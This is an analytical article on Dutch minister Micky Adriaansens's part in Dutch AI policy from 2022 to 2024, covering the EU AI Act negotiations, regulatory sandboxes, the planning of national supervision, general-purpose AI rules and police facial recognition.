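# Micky Adriaansens on Dutch AI policy, the EU AI Act and AI investment

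## Who Adriaansens is and what she was responsible for

Micky Adriaansens (born 1964) is a Dutch lawyer, manager and politician who served as Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy from 10 January 2022 to 2 July 2024, in Prime Minister Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet. Like Rutte, she belongs to the VVD, a centre-right liberal party. Most of the negotiations on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, took place during her term. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The member states agreed on a common text in December 2022 and reached a political agreement with the European Parliament in December 2023. The law entered into force in August 2024, a month after she left office. She argued for a single set of European rules without stricter Dutch ones, and for public funding for AI research, companies and chips.

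According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Micky Adriaansens*, a curriculum vitae from January 2022, Adriaansens studied health policy and Dutch law in Rotterdam and was an insolvency lawyer at AKD from 1991 to 1999. She then spent four years as a consultant at Twynstra Gudde, an advisory firm in Amersfoort, and thirteen years in the care sector. There she was a director at a home-care organisation, then director of the national physiotherapists' association, then chair of the board of Triade, a care institution in Flevoland. She returned to Twynstra Gudde as chief executive in 2016.

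Adriaansens entered the Senate (Eerste Kamer) in June 2019. The Senate's president noted at her farewell in March 2022 that it was her first political post. She chaired the health committee and spoke on education and justice bills. She became a minister two and a half years after entering the Senate.

After the cabinet left office, she moved to Nyenrode Business University, which she has chaired since 1 February 2025 (Nyenrode, 2025). She was still chair in March 2026, when Nyenrode appointed a new rector (Nyenrode, 2026), and Nyenrode's *University Board* page lists her as head of the three-member board.

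### Her share of AI policy, and Van Huffelen's

Members of the Rutte cabinet shared responsibility for AI. Four of them divided up digital policy in a letter of 8 March 2022 to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament (*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2022). Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary (a junior minister) for digitalisation at the Ministry of the Interior, had overall direction. Adriaansens was responsible for the digital economy, digital infrastructure, telecoms, innovation policy, policy for attracting companies, and the European digital single market. The justice minister coordinated cybersecurity, another minister handled data protection, and the education and health ministries kept responsibility for digital matters in their own fields.

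The cabinet was proud of Van Huffelen's post and let her use the title "Minister for Digitalisation" abroad. Danai van Weerdenburg, a member of parliament for the right-wing PVV, disputed that the post was new, pointing out that a state secretary in the previous cabinet had already had the same tasks without the title.

She said so on 25 January 2023, in a committee debate on AI that shows how the division worked in practice. According to the edited verbatim record, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), Adriaansens spoke about investment, skills, data sharing between companies and contacts with countries outside the EU. Van Huffelen spoke about the government's own algorithms, covering the public register of them and the search through the ministries for risk models that used people's ethnic origin. When a member asked about the Council of Europe's AI treaty, Adriaansens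 cited the division of tasks and passed the question to Van Huffelen. The treaty is easy to confuse with the AI Act, but the Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation with more members than the EU, and Canada and the United States also took part in the talks. Van Huffelen told the committee that the AI Act was partly economic in origin, while the treaty was about human rights. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), from June that year, shows that members of parliament sent their written questions on the treaty to her alone.

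Adriaansens and Van Huffelen shared responsibility for the AI Act. *Fiche* (Kaag, 2021), the first Dutch assessment of the proposal, which the foreign minister sent to parliament in May 2021, made the ministries of Economic Affairs, Justice and the Interior jointly responsible. In the January 2023 debate, both women answered questions about the law. Adriaansens explained the rule that people must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and Van Huffelen explained the fundamental rights checks that developers of high-risk systems would have to carry out.

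Adriaansens's sole responsibility was mostly for communication between the EU negotiations and parliament. The member states dealt with the AI Act in the Telecom Council, the meeting of EU ministers for telecoms and digital affairs, and she sent parliament the agendas and reports of its meetings, including those on the agenda of the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). The digital affairs committee also asked her for a timeline for the law, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verzoek om informatie t.b.v. stand van zaken Verordening Kunstmatige Intelligentie (AI)* (2022). It is therefore fair to hold her accountable for how the Netherlands negotiated, but a stretch to treat the content of the Dutch position as hers alone.

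### The AI Act's risk categories

The AI Act has four risk levels, and the duties attached to an AI system depend mainly on what people use it for. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), the cabinet before Adriaansens's explained that these duties depend on the possible risk to people, not on how advanced the algorithm is. Under the 2021 proposal, a simple decision tree that ranked job applicants would have carried heavy duties, and a large neural network that sorted holiday photos almost none.

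| Risk level | Examples from the 2021 proposal | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Manipulating people's behaviour, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring, real-time biometric identification by police in public places | A ban, with some exceptions for the police |
| High | AI as a safety component of machines or toys; AI for hiring, education, law enforcement, asylum and public services | Strict duties, and an assessment before the system goes on the market |
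| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition | A duty to make clear that AI is involved |
| Minimal or none | Most other systems | Voluntary codes of conduct |

Most of the argument was about the high-risk level, because the costs fall there. The company or public body that develops a high-risk system, which the law calls the provider, has to show in advance, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets requirements on data, human oversight, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system, the same mark that toys and machines carry. It has to repeat the process after any substantial change.

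A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, or if its use is on a separate list. In the first case, the existing inspection procedures for that product apply. The list is made up largely of public-sector uses but also includes finance and recruitment. For a system on the list, the proposal required the provider to carry out or commission a documented assessment and register the system in a database run by the Commission. Organisations that only use a high-risk system have lighter duties.

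The final law kept the four levels and added rules for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission had not proposed in 2021. These models can perform many different tasks, and developers can build them into many other systems. By June 2024 the Dutch government was telling the Tweede Kamer that providers would have to share information about how the models work.

### How a minister influences an EU law

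A Dutch minister has no veto over a law like the AI Act. As Kaag's assessment set out, the member states decided by qualified majority and the European Parliament had an equal say. A qualified majority is at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Netherlands has about 4% of that population, so its influence depends on persuading other member states, preferably early.

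Officials do most of the work. Soon after the Commission publishes a proposal, a working group of Dutch ministries writes an assessment, and the cabinet sends it to parliament. The responsible ministries then agree on instructions for the Dutch negotiators, who go through the draft article by article with the other member states in working groups in Brussels. A minister can influence this stage by deciding what goes into the instructions. Adriaansens told the January 2023 committee that the Netherlands had pressed in these talks for changes to regulatory sandboxes, arrangements in which a supervisor and an AI developer work out how a system can meet the law. The stage ends when the ministers adopt a common text, the Council position, which they did for the AI Act in December 2022.

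The next stage is the trilogue, a series of closed meetings in which the Council, the Parliament and the Commission bargain over the final text. The government that holds the Council's rotating presidency speaks for all the member states, and any other government has to work through it. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023. When the Dutch parliament wanted watermarks on AI-generated material that draws on copyrighted work, the cabinet took the request to the Spanish presidency, as it reported in October 2023 in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023).

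The Dutch parliament takes no part in any of these meetings, but it can influence its own ministers. Before a Telecom Council, members of parliament receive an agenda with the cabinet's intentions, and they can ask questions, hold a debate or pass a motion. Two members, Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the social-liberal D66, got a motion passed on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see on online platforms. The cabinet then supported the European Parliament's wish to class these as high-risk. But when VVD members asked how the other governments felt about it and what outcome to expect, the cabinet answered that everything was still open and that negotiating positions were not public. Members could add to what the Dutch government asked for, but they had no good way of finding out how hard anyone pushed for it.

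In the January 2023 debate, Rajkowski suggested "value alignment", meaning that advanced AI should always act on values people consider important, and asked how to build that in. Adriaansens thanked her for the innovative suggestion and promised to take it into the EU decision-making, but did not name any article it might change.

### What she inherited, and the caretaker year

The Dutch position on the AI Act predated Adriaansens's time as minister. Her predecessor, Stef Blok, also of the VVD, belonged to the cabinet that welcomed the Commission's proposal in May 2021. That cabinet liked the idea of stricter duties for high-risk systems and thought the EU could set a world standard, but it also had a fair number of complaints. It thought the definition of AI was so broad that it could cover every algorithmic information system, including many that people don't usually think of as AI. It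 also found the wording of the bans ambiguous and thought it was unclear when an organisation counted as a provider, particularly a public body that builds software for its own use.

Blok, Grapperhaus and Dekker (2021) answered parliament's questions in October 2021, in *Beantwoording schriftelijk overleg BNC-fiches AI en reactie brief Rathenau Instituut*. By then, workshops in which the Commission went through the draft with the member states had made some of this clearer, but much was still open. The cabinet supported the four risk levels but was still working on its position on the law's scope, and it had not decided which Dutch supervisor should take the lead. VVD members were worried about compliance costs, which they said the Commission put at about €10,000 for developers of high-risk systems. According to the Tweede Kamer record, the cabinet agreed that the law must stay affordable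 for small firms but admitted that it still had to look into the costs for Dutch ones. It planned to run a test with small businesses and use the results in the negotiations.

Adriaansens took over a general direction, a list of unfinished questions, and a 2021 report on AI by the government's scientific council, the WRR, that still had no reply. In her first months she also had to answer for meetings she had not attended. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2022) covers, among other things, a Telecom Council of 3 December 2021, five weeks before she took office.

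The cabinet resigned in July 2023 after the coalition parties failed to agree on asylum policy, and stayed on as a caretaker for almost a year. A Dutch caretaker cabinet continues with current business, but parliament can set aside subjects it considers too controversial for ministers who have resigned. The AI Act was not held up. The trilogue continued that autumn, Adriaansens and Van Huffelen kept answering questions about it, and a political agreement was reached in December 2023. New Dutch plans could be held up, however, so if few of them date from her last year, that is weak evidence of what she wanted.

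### Her own words and the cabinet's

Adriaansens left two main kinds of statement about AI, and the debate transcripts are the better evidence of what she thought. Parliamentary reporters tidy up the language, but the words are what she said in the room, often in reply to an interruption that no official could have scripted.

Even there she was defending the policy of a whole cabinet, but her wording helps show when she was also giving her own view. In January 2023 Van Weerdenburg asked more than once why the government would not set up a coordination centre for AI. According to the Tweede Kamer transcript, Adriaansens eventually replied that "the cabinet" considered the existing coordination sufficient. Later Rajkowski complained that organisations were afraid to share data even when privacy law allowed it. Adriaansens said that she understood the hesitation but thought it a waste, and that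 she attached great importance to the matter herself. The second answer is much better evidence of a personal view.

The other kind is the written answer. Members of parliament put their questions on the Telecom Council to Adriaansens and Van Huffelen together, and the replies in the October 2023 Tweede Kamer record are headed "Antwoord kabinet" (the cabinet's answer). Both had signed an earlier set that month, in *Brief Schriftelijk Overleg beantwoording verslag Telecomraad 2 juni 2023* (Adriaansens and Van Huffelen, 2023). Replies like these are good evidence of the Dutch position, which she presented and had to defend, but poor evidence of who wanted it. In one of them, the cabinet said the Netherlands would keep pressing for a duty to tell people when a high-risk system has played a part in a decision about them, and gave as its reason a motion by Renske Leijten, a member for the opposition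 Socialist Party.

Six members of the cabinet sent the reply to the WRR, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), so no sentence in it can safely be attributed to one of them. Six weeks later Adriaansens alone sent parliament the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Strategie Digitale Economie* (2022), with a covering letter in the first person about her plans for the digital economy. Her officials probably drafted much of it, but its priorities are those of her own ministry.

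## Her case for one set of European rules, and who would enforce them

Adriaansens argued for common European rules in the committee debate of 25 January 2023. In a question about China, the D66 member Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked how AI could make the Netherlands more self-reliant. According to the Tweede Kamer transcript, Adriaansens replied that the first step was to work together in Europe, by investing and by regulating. She said Europe is strong when the whole Union has the same rules. AI systems from outside the EU must meet those rules too, which lets Europe set a standard. She thought such regulation would also strengthen the European AI market.

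The claim about equal rules is the usual argument for a single market. A Dutch start-up whose hiring software complies with the law at home can sell it in 26 other countries without repeating the compliance work. The demand on foreign suppliers answers the complaint that regulation handicaps European firms, at least within Europe, because an American company that sells hiring software in Rotterdam has the same duties. Her claim about a stronger market is less convincing. Rules might help if people avoid AI because they don't trust it. Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary responsible for the digital economy in 2026, made this argument for the AI Act in Digital Government's *Consultation on AI Act implementation bill now open* (2026). But customers who trust AI more may be just as likely to buy it from an American company.

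Rajkowski, from Adriaansens's own party, had argued for European rules earlier in the debate because she thought rules for the Netherlands alone would bring bureaucracy and slow innovation. Later she added that the country would never match what China and the United States spend on AI. Europe's strength, she said, was in norms, which it could spread through the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies elsewhere to adopt EU rules because they want to sell in the EU.

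### D66's objection

Dekker-Abdulaziz, who was also chairing the meeting, accepted that a single market needs common rules. But she asked what would happen if a country such as the Netherlands wanted to protect human rights better than the others, and whether the AI Act would punish it.

Adriaansens called herself a great advocate of equality in Europe. She said the Netherlands had to take care not to make its own rules heavier out of ambition, which she thought would be very harmful to the country's position in the long run. She understood the temptation to do a bit more, as the Dutch also did on climate, because human rights were "a very noble aim". She said the Netherlands should work actively in Europe to bring other countries along.

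Dekker-Abdulaziz agreed about working at the European level, but replied that human rights were a noble aim and also vitally important. She asked what the Netherlands would do if a company released an AI system for insurance that excluded people.

This is a strong objection. Earlier in the debate she had described Robin, a student who could not take an online exam during the pandemic because her skin colour kept the camera from recognising her. Someone in Robin's position needs help now, and persuading a majority of European governments can take years and may fail. The Netherlands also had its own reason to want more protection. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and parliament then called for an end to risk models based on ethnicity. On Adriaansens's approach, a country that has learned from such a failure has to wait for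 countries without that experience to agree before it can strengthen its rules.

Her point about a level playing field is also weaker for insurance than for exports, because a stricter Dutch rule would bind a German or American insurer in the Netherlands as much as a Dutch one. The better argument for her position is that if every country added its own requirements, suppliers would need 27 versions of a product, and some would skip a small market. That is a real problem, but it has to be weighed against the harm to the people the system shuts out, which she did not do.

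She answered the insurance question by saying that the national supervisor could intervene, take measures and raise the case in the European AI Board, where representatives of the member states would work towards a common approach. She sounded less certain about this than about equal rules. She said other arrangements were possible, but this was what the European talks had produced, and "we do have to see whether it works".

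She did not say whether a country may go further than the AI Act. The final law mostly keeps the rules the same across the EU. Under its first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the law explicitly allows it, as it does for rules that protect workers.

Her alternative was to bring other countries along, and the evidence on how well that worked is mixed. Rajkowski credited the Netherlands with getting a complaints procedure into the draft, though she was praising a minister from her own party. The Dutch government had less success with a duty to notify people affected by high-risk systems. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer in October 2023, the cabinet admitted that it had pressed for this duty in the Council but had not got it into the Council's text. The European Parliament then proposed a broader duty, covering companies as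 well as public bodies, and the final law contains one.

More than three years after the debate, the cabinet answered the insurance question more precisely in a letter about supervision dated 20 April 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026). The financial markets authority (AFM) and the central bank (DNB) would supervise AI that sets the price of health and life insurance, and the AP would do so outside financial services. Car and home insurance are not on the high-risk list. An insurer that used AI to turn away drivers from certain neighbourhoods would still be subject to other laws, such as those on discrimination and privacy, which Van Huffelen had said in 2023 already applied. For systems on the list, certain organisations must carry out a test before using them, but only from December 2027, according to *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026),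 an article in the Dutch IT magazine Computable.

### Sandboxes and the fear of sharing data

Adriaansens wanted to help companies follow the common rules rather than exempt them. When Rajkowski asked about regulatory sandboxes, Adriaansens told the committee, "We are a believer in those sandboxes". She saw them mainly as a way to reach small and medium-sized firms, which seldom have a lawyer who can work out whether a new product is high-risk and what follows if it is.

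A sandbox has room for only a few firms, so in the Council negotiations the Netherlands sought compulsory reports on the questions that came up and how the participants had resolved them. The supervisors would share these reports, gradually building up what Adriaansens called a "body of knowledge" that firms outside the sandbox could use too. This was a sensible request, because without reports a sandbox only gives free legal advice to a handful of companies, and may even give them an advantage over competitors who didn't get in.

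The cabinet kept this position after the debate. In October 2023 VVD members worried that the size of the new law would discourage newcomers, and the cabinet replied that supervisors could use what they learned in sandboxes to explain the rules better to everyone. By 1 December 2023 the cabinet was preparing the sandboxes, it told the Tweede Kamer. It also promised practical guidelines and efforts to limit costs for small businesses, and pointed to test facilities where firms could make a system comply before putting it on the market.

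Under the plan of April 2026, all the Dutch supervisors would jointly run a single sandbox for questions from every sector. They would offer legal and technical advice, but no computing facilities or data, and they could not suspend any rules. In 2023 Rajkowski had spoken of a place where start-ups could experiment with new forms of AI. The cabinet's plan was closer to an advice desk, and closer to how Adriaansens had described a sandbox.

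She relied on the supervisor again when the committee discussed organisations' fear of sharing data. Rajkowski described someone who had developed an AI tool to relieve judges of simple cases. He had obtained approval at every level, but the organisations that held the data were still reluctant to share it. Adriaansens thought that someone who refuses to share data has at least done nothing wrong, while the benefits of sharing come later and often go to other people. She had discussed this with the AP and said it was willing to give organisations more certainty about what they may do. She also suggested that the Dutch AI Coalition, a network of about 500 companies, public bodies and research institutions, could spread the knowledge.

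She attributed this partly to nervousness, but also to the fact that often only the organisation that holds the data decides who may use them. She looked to the Data Act, another European law then still under negotiation, to give users of cloud services and internet-connected devices a clearer right to use their own data.

### Copyright and "value alignment AI"

Adriaansens gave her least careful answer on copyright. Dekker-Abdulaziz asked whether she worried about AI systems using photos and data without permission. Adriaansens first explained that any processing of personal data needs a legal basis, whether or not AI is involved. Dekker-Abdulaziz had meant ChatGPT's use of texts from the internet, some of which were under copyright. Adriaansens said that copyright simply applied, "so that is not allowed". She thought the rules were clear but difficult to apply to something that moved so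 fast.

In its written answers of October 2023, the cabinet explained that training AI is a form of text and data mining, for which the Dutch Copyright Act has an exception. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the maker has expressly reserved the right. Makers who do so can refuse permission or ask for payment. Training is therefore allowed by default, which is nearly the reverse of what Adriaansens had told the committee. The cabinet also noted that courts abroad were still considering whether such training was lawful in every case.

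The exchange on "value alignment AI" is easy to overrate because a large literature now uses that phrase. Rajkowski raised the idea on behalf of the Party for the Animals as well as the VVD. She argued that if AI has a large effect on people, their surroundings and society, there must be ethical guidance beforehand, and companies should not be able to simply put the technology on the market.

Adriaansens connected the idea to the purpose of the AI Act, which was to set conditions that reduce the risk of serious harm. She thought it would be good to see whether something could be done with value alignment and what form it should take. She promised to bring the idea into the EU decision-making, but this did not commit the Netherlands to proposing a text or mean that the law would contain such a requirement.

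At the end of the meeting the chair read out five commitments by the two ministers. Only one, a study of how digitalisation affects sustainability, was Adriaansens's, and none concerned value alignment. The cabinet also didn't mention value alignment in its long written answers on the negotiations that October. On this evidence, she promised only to consider the idea, though Dutch officials may still have raised it in a working group in Brussels.

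### Planning for supervision, 2022–2023

Much of her case depended on the supervisor, who was to stop the insurer, advise start-ups and reassure organisations about data. The supervisor would also hear complaints from people who suspected a chatbot of posing as a human, although Adriaansens admitted that it would be better to prevent this. But the Netherlands had not yet decided who would enforce the AI Act. Her predecessor Blok had wanted to wait for the final European text before assigning the task, according to MLex's *Dutch AI regulator to be assigned when EU law finalized, minister says*.

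The country did have a new directorate at the AP to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, launched the week before the debate. Adriaansens gave it as one reason the Netherlands did not need a separate AI coordination centre. Kauthar Bouchallikh of the green-left party GroenLinks welcomed the directorate but doubted whether the AP could handle the work. She said the AP had been short of money for years, and that research had shown it needed about twice its budget for its existing tasks. She did not want to find out a year later that the new task had needed more money too.

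Van Huffelen, not Adriaansens, answered Bouchallikh. She began by reading out a reply from ChatGPT, which was fluent and empty, as she herself remarked, and Bouchallikh pointed out that she was still waiting for an answer. Van Huffelen then gave the figures for the algorithm task, which were €1 million in 2023 and €3.6 million in 2024. She said she had discussed this with the AP and there was no shortage "at the moment", and she promised to look again after the first year. The answer was reasonable for a directorate that had just started, but it only covered coordination, and nobody could yet say what enforcing the AI Act would cost.

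The other question was how many supervisors there should be. Rajkowski had visited a flower auction that was working on AI to move its carts. She said such a system has little to do with human rights, and whoever checks it needs to know the sector. The cabinet made the same case more formally in October 2023, arguing that a supervisor judging AI that prioritises hospital patients or supports a court needs to know hospitals or courts as well as algorithms and data management.

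D66 members asked whether several supervisors would end up passing responsibility to one another, and which ones the cabinet had in mind besides the AP. The cabinet named none. It said that good cooperation was necessary, that it had started consulting all the digital supervisors, and that the details depended on the final text of the law. It gave a fair account of why specialists are needed but did not address the members' concern, and it could not yet say which office would have to take up a person's complaint.

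### The plan of April 2026

Member states had until August 2025 to designate their supervisors under the AI Act, and the Netherlands missed that deadline. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* reported that the AP called on the newly formed government in March 2026 to speed up implementation. Aerdts sent parliament the supervision plan the following month. She wrote that the cabinet had chosen to design the system carefully and had accepted that the Dutch law would probably be late.

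The plan largely follows advice from the AP and the RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, and settles on ten supervisors:

| Area | Proposed supervisor |
| --- | --- |
| Most high-risk uses, including hiring, education, benefits, policing and migration | AP |
| Banned practices and the duty to be open about AI | AP, with a role for the AFM and DNB at financial institutions |
| Credit scores, and the pricing of health and life insurance | AFM and DNB for financial services, AP for other services |
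| Critical infrastructure | RDI or the transport inspectorate, depending on the sector |
| AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | The five inspectorates that already check these products |
| AI used by the courts | The procurator general at the Supreme Court, and the president of the Council of State's judicial division |

The cabinet thus kept to the sectoral approach of 2023, but it also acted on D66's worry. Where no existing supervisor fits, the AP supervises the whole area, so that fewer cases are left without a clear supervisor. The RDI becomes the central contact point for questions, and the two coordinate the rest. The AP would also have a separate board member for the AI Act, whose consent it would need for decisions under that law. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models itself.

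Some boundaries between authorities will still cause trouble. The consumer products authority covers machines used by consumers and the labour inspectorate covers those used by professionals, but many machines are sold to both. Someone manipulated by a lender's chatbot would have to go to the AFM, but to the AP if the chatbot belonged to a shop. The central contact point should help people find the right office, but it is separate from the AP, which has the most work.

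Bouchallikh's question about money is also still open. In the April letter the cabinet wrote that the new tasks might require extra funding or a change of priorities within existing budgets, and the supervisors were still working out the costs. The national budget for 2027, published in September, gives the AP as a whole €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026, and the AP's budget falls to €49.4 million by 2030, according to Monterie (2026) in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. The AP says it needs €100 million. These amounts cover all its work, so they are not comparable with the €3.6 million for algorithms, but the gap between what the AP gets and what it says it needs is close to the one Bouchallikh described in 2023. The AP also has a backlog of privacy complaints, and it is now supposed to take on the largest share of the work under the AI Act.

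The implementation bill is still far from becoming law. The public consultation ran until 1 June 2026. The Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, the part of the ministry that drafted the bill, planned to bring it before the council of ministers around the summer and then ask the Council of State for advice. The cabinet can submit the bill to parliament only once the funding is complete, and both houses must then approve it. In September Monterie still described the AP's coordinating role as a future task.

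The European rules apply in the meantime. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duty to be open about AI since 2 August 2026, as Monterie (2026) reported in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*. But the Dutch supervisors only get their formal powers under the AI Act when the national law takes effect. Until then they must rely on the laws they already enforce. The AP can act if an algorithm misuses personal data, and the consumer authority can act if one misleads customers. This is awkward for Adriaansens's argument, because companies only have a level playing field if every country enforces the rules. She was responsible for the early planning, not for the delay after July 2024, but in 2023 she and her colleagues warned far more often about extra Dutch rules than about late Dutch enforcement.

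## The Dutch position on general-purpose AI and police use

The EU's telecoms ministers adopted the Council position unanimously on 6 December 2022. In *Geannoteerde agenda formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*, Adriaansens (2022) told parliament two weeks before the meeting that the cabinet would agree to the text because it contained most of what the Netherlands had asked for. She listed four additions made at Dutch request: public bodies would have to register the high-risk systems they use, people could complain to a supervisor, developers would have to consider fundamental rights in their risk analysis, and supervisors would learn more from sandboxes. Systems that decide who is entitled to benefits were on the high-risk list, which mattered in the Netherlands after the childcare benefits scandal.

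At the meeting, the Netherlands supported the text and asked for its points to be kept in the talks with the Parliament (Adriaansens and Van Huffelen, 2022, *Verslag formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*). All the member states said they were satisfied, so some of the points the Netherlands won may have faced little opposition.

The ministers' report on the meeting, held only six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, does not mention general-purpose AI. *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Adriaansens, 2023), sent to parliament the following October, puts general-purpose AI first among the Dutch priorities for the trilogue.

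### Two ways to regulate general-purpose AI

In that letter she gave ChatGPT as an example of a general-purpose system and GPT-4 as the foundation model underneath it. The Council had written rules for general-purpose systems, and the Parliament had written rules for foundation models. The cabinet compared the two texts in its written answers of 20 October 2023 to the Tweede Kamer.

| | Council text | Parliament text |
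| --- | --- | --- |
| What the rules cover | General-purpose systems that people can use for high-risk purposes | Foundation models, whatever their use |
| Duties of the original supplier | The same type as for high-risk systems, with details to follow in implementing acts | Duties in the law itself, including risk mitigation and data management |
| Can the supplier rule out high-risk use? | Yes, in good faith, and its duties then lapse | No |
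| Who becomes the provider of a new high-risk system? | Anyone who puts the system to a high-risk use or builds it into a high-risk system | Only someone who substantially modifies the system |
| Help for that new provider | Assistance and the necessary information | Far-reaching assistance |

A hospital might, for example, want a general-purpose chatbot to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. This hypothetical example assumes that such triage is high-risk under both texts.

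Under the Council text, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it gives the chatbot a new purpose, even if it doesn't change the software. It has to test and document the system and arrange human oversight before using it on patients. The chatbot's supplier must help and has its own duties, but these lapse if it has ruled out high-risk use in good faith. The hospital then has to meet the requirements alone or find another product.

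Under the Parliament text, the hospital becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the chatbot, for example by retraining it on patient records, and the supplier must then help it. If its nurses only type symptoms into the standard version, the hospital has none of a provider's duties. In that case, nobody has to show in advance that the chatbot can tell a heart attack from heartburn, although the developer of the foundation model still has to limit the model's general risks.

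The cabinet rightly called this a gap that the final law had to close. An untested standard product is at least as dangerous to patients as an adapted one, and the Parliament's text would have rewarded hospitals for skipping the adaptation. The weak point of the Council text was the exclusion, which a supplier could use to escape its duties by adding a sentence to its terms of use. Its effect would have depended on how strictly supervisors read "good faith".

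The cabinet also wanted to go further than the Council text. It wanted suppliers to give essential information to everyone who builds on their systems, not only to makers of high-risk systems. It also wanted some complex systems to meet requirements whatever their use, because they could help people spread disinformation or write harmful code. Rules based on use do little to prevent this, since criminals who use a chatbot to write malware will not carry out a conformity assessment.

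### The case for "mandatory self-regulation"

France, Germany and Italy disagreed. In a joint discussion paper in November 2023, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, they supported the AI Act but wanted to leave foundation models to codes of conduct. According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, they argued that the risks lie in what people do with AI rather than in the technology.

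There is a good case for this. The same model can be used to summarise a novel or reject a job applicant, and its developer cannot foresee every use. The AI Act already had strict duties for recruitment software. Adding duties for the model itself would raise the cost of every use, including harmless ones, and Europe's few developers, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had far less money to cover it than OpenAI or Google. A code is also easier to change than an EU regulation, which takes years to amend.

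Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) reported that the three governments wanted commitments that would bind large and small companies alike. Developers would publish technical data sheets with information about their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. A European body would draw up guidelines, but companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches.

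Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made much the same argument to the Dutch government at a round table in August 2023. They said the risk was mainly in the use of AI, and one participant compared a model to a hammer. In its answers of 20 October, the cabinet still listed mandatory self-regulation as one option, alongside external audits and checks by supervisors. It also thought that some duties, such as mitigating risks, would work better for a specific system than for the model inside it.

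### The cabinet's answer

Members of D66 then asked the cabinet to confirm that codes of conduct were not enough. Its reply of 1 December 2023, in the Tweede Kamer record, was firmer than anything it had written in October. It said that foundation models can carry inherent risks and that the AI Act should therefore place proportionate duties on their developers. It wanted:

- clear definitions that would hold up as the technology changed;
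- transparency from the developers of all foundation models, so that others could build on them safely;
- preferably a duty to analyse and mitigate risks, at least for larger and more complex models that could cause "systemic risks";
- strong and clearly organised European supervision.

The cabinet held that systemic risks had to include risks to public safety and human rights. It considered codes of practice insufficient on their own but was willing to let them fill in the details of legal duties if enforcement was strong.

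The slogans exaggerate the gap between the two sides, which both wanted transparency from every developer and a role for a European body. They disagreed about whether the law itself should require developers to look for dangers and reduce them, and about how soon to punish those that didn't.

The cabinet had the better argument on this point. A model's developer can test whether it writes malware and train it not to, whereas a toolmaker can't make a hammer that is unable to break windows. A hospital or a small software company usually can't do this testing and training for a model it has bought. The worry about costs was reasonable, but the cabinet addressed much of it by insisting on risk duties only for the larger models. Foreign developers selling in Europe would have the same duties, as the cabinet had reminded the Tweede Kamer on 2 October.

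### What Adriaansens herself said about severe risks

Her own remarks on foundation models are much vaguer. In the committee debate of 30 May 2023, Van Weerdenburg of the PVV said the Parliament wanted to treat all generative AI as high-risk whatever its use, and asked what the minister thought. Adriaansens replied that this was new and needed a careful look. She said the opportunities mattered, but the risks of foundation models were real too. Van Weerdenburg complained that she still hadn't heard the minister's own opinion and asked twice more. According to the Tweede Kamer transcript, Adriaansens finally said that the Netherlands' starting point was to support rules for foundation models, but that they had to be the right rules and leave room for innovation.

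Adriaansens did not say which risks she meant. She said nothing about AI helping people make weapons, escaping human control or causing a catastrophe, and no member asked her about them. She welcomed only one specific requirement, the Parliament's proposal that developers make large models as energy-efficient as possible.

She did not speak in the short plenary debate of 18 October 2023, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023* (2023). Van Huffelen, who answered alone, advised against a motion by Van Weerdenburg that asked for a narrow definition of general-purpose AI and more attention to uses than to models. Van Huffelen said the cabinet wanted a broad definition and would look at the risks of both.

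Specific dangers appear only in the letters and written answers, which give the cabinet's position. Neither debate shows whether Adriaansens worried about catastrophic risks or thought them far-fetched.

### Facial recognition by the police

On police use, too, Adriaansens presented the Dutch position in writing. When D66 raised biometric data in the May debate, Van Huffelen replied.

Real-time biometric identification usually means comparing the faces of passers-by on camera with a list of people the police are looking for. The Parliament wanted to ban the police from doing this in public places. The Council also wanted a ban, but with exceptions for finding specific victims of crime, preventing serious threats such as terrorist attacks, and tracking down people suspected of serious offences. A country could use these exceptions only if its own law provided for them, and a court or an independent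 authority would normally have to approve each use beforehand.

The cabinet supported a ban with exceptions but wanted to narrow the Council's exceptions in three places:

- A threat to people's lives should have to be imminent, while the Council text asked only for a specific and substantial one.
- A threat to "health" should no longer be a reason to use the technology.
- The police should not be able to use it for any offence outside the agreed European list just because national law allowed a sentence of five years or more.

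It gave a reason only for the last of these. Countries largely set their own sentences, so a government that criminalized homosexuality could use the cameras to search for gay people. The change on health was sensible too, since "health" might have covered someone who broke quarantine.

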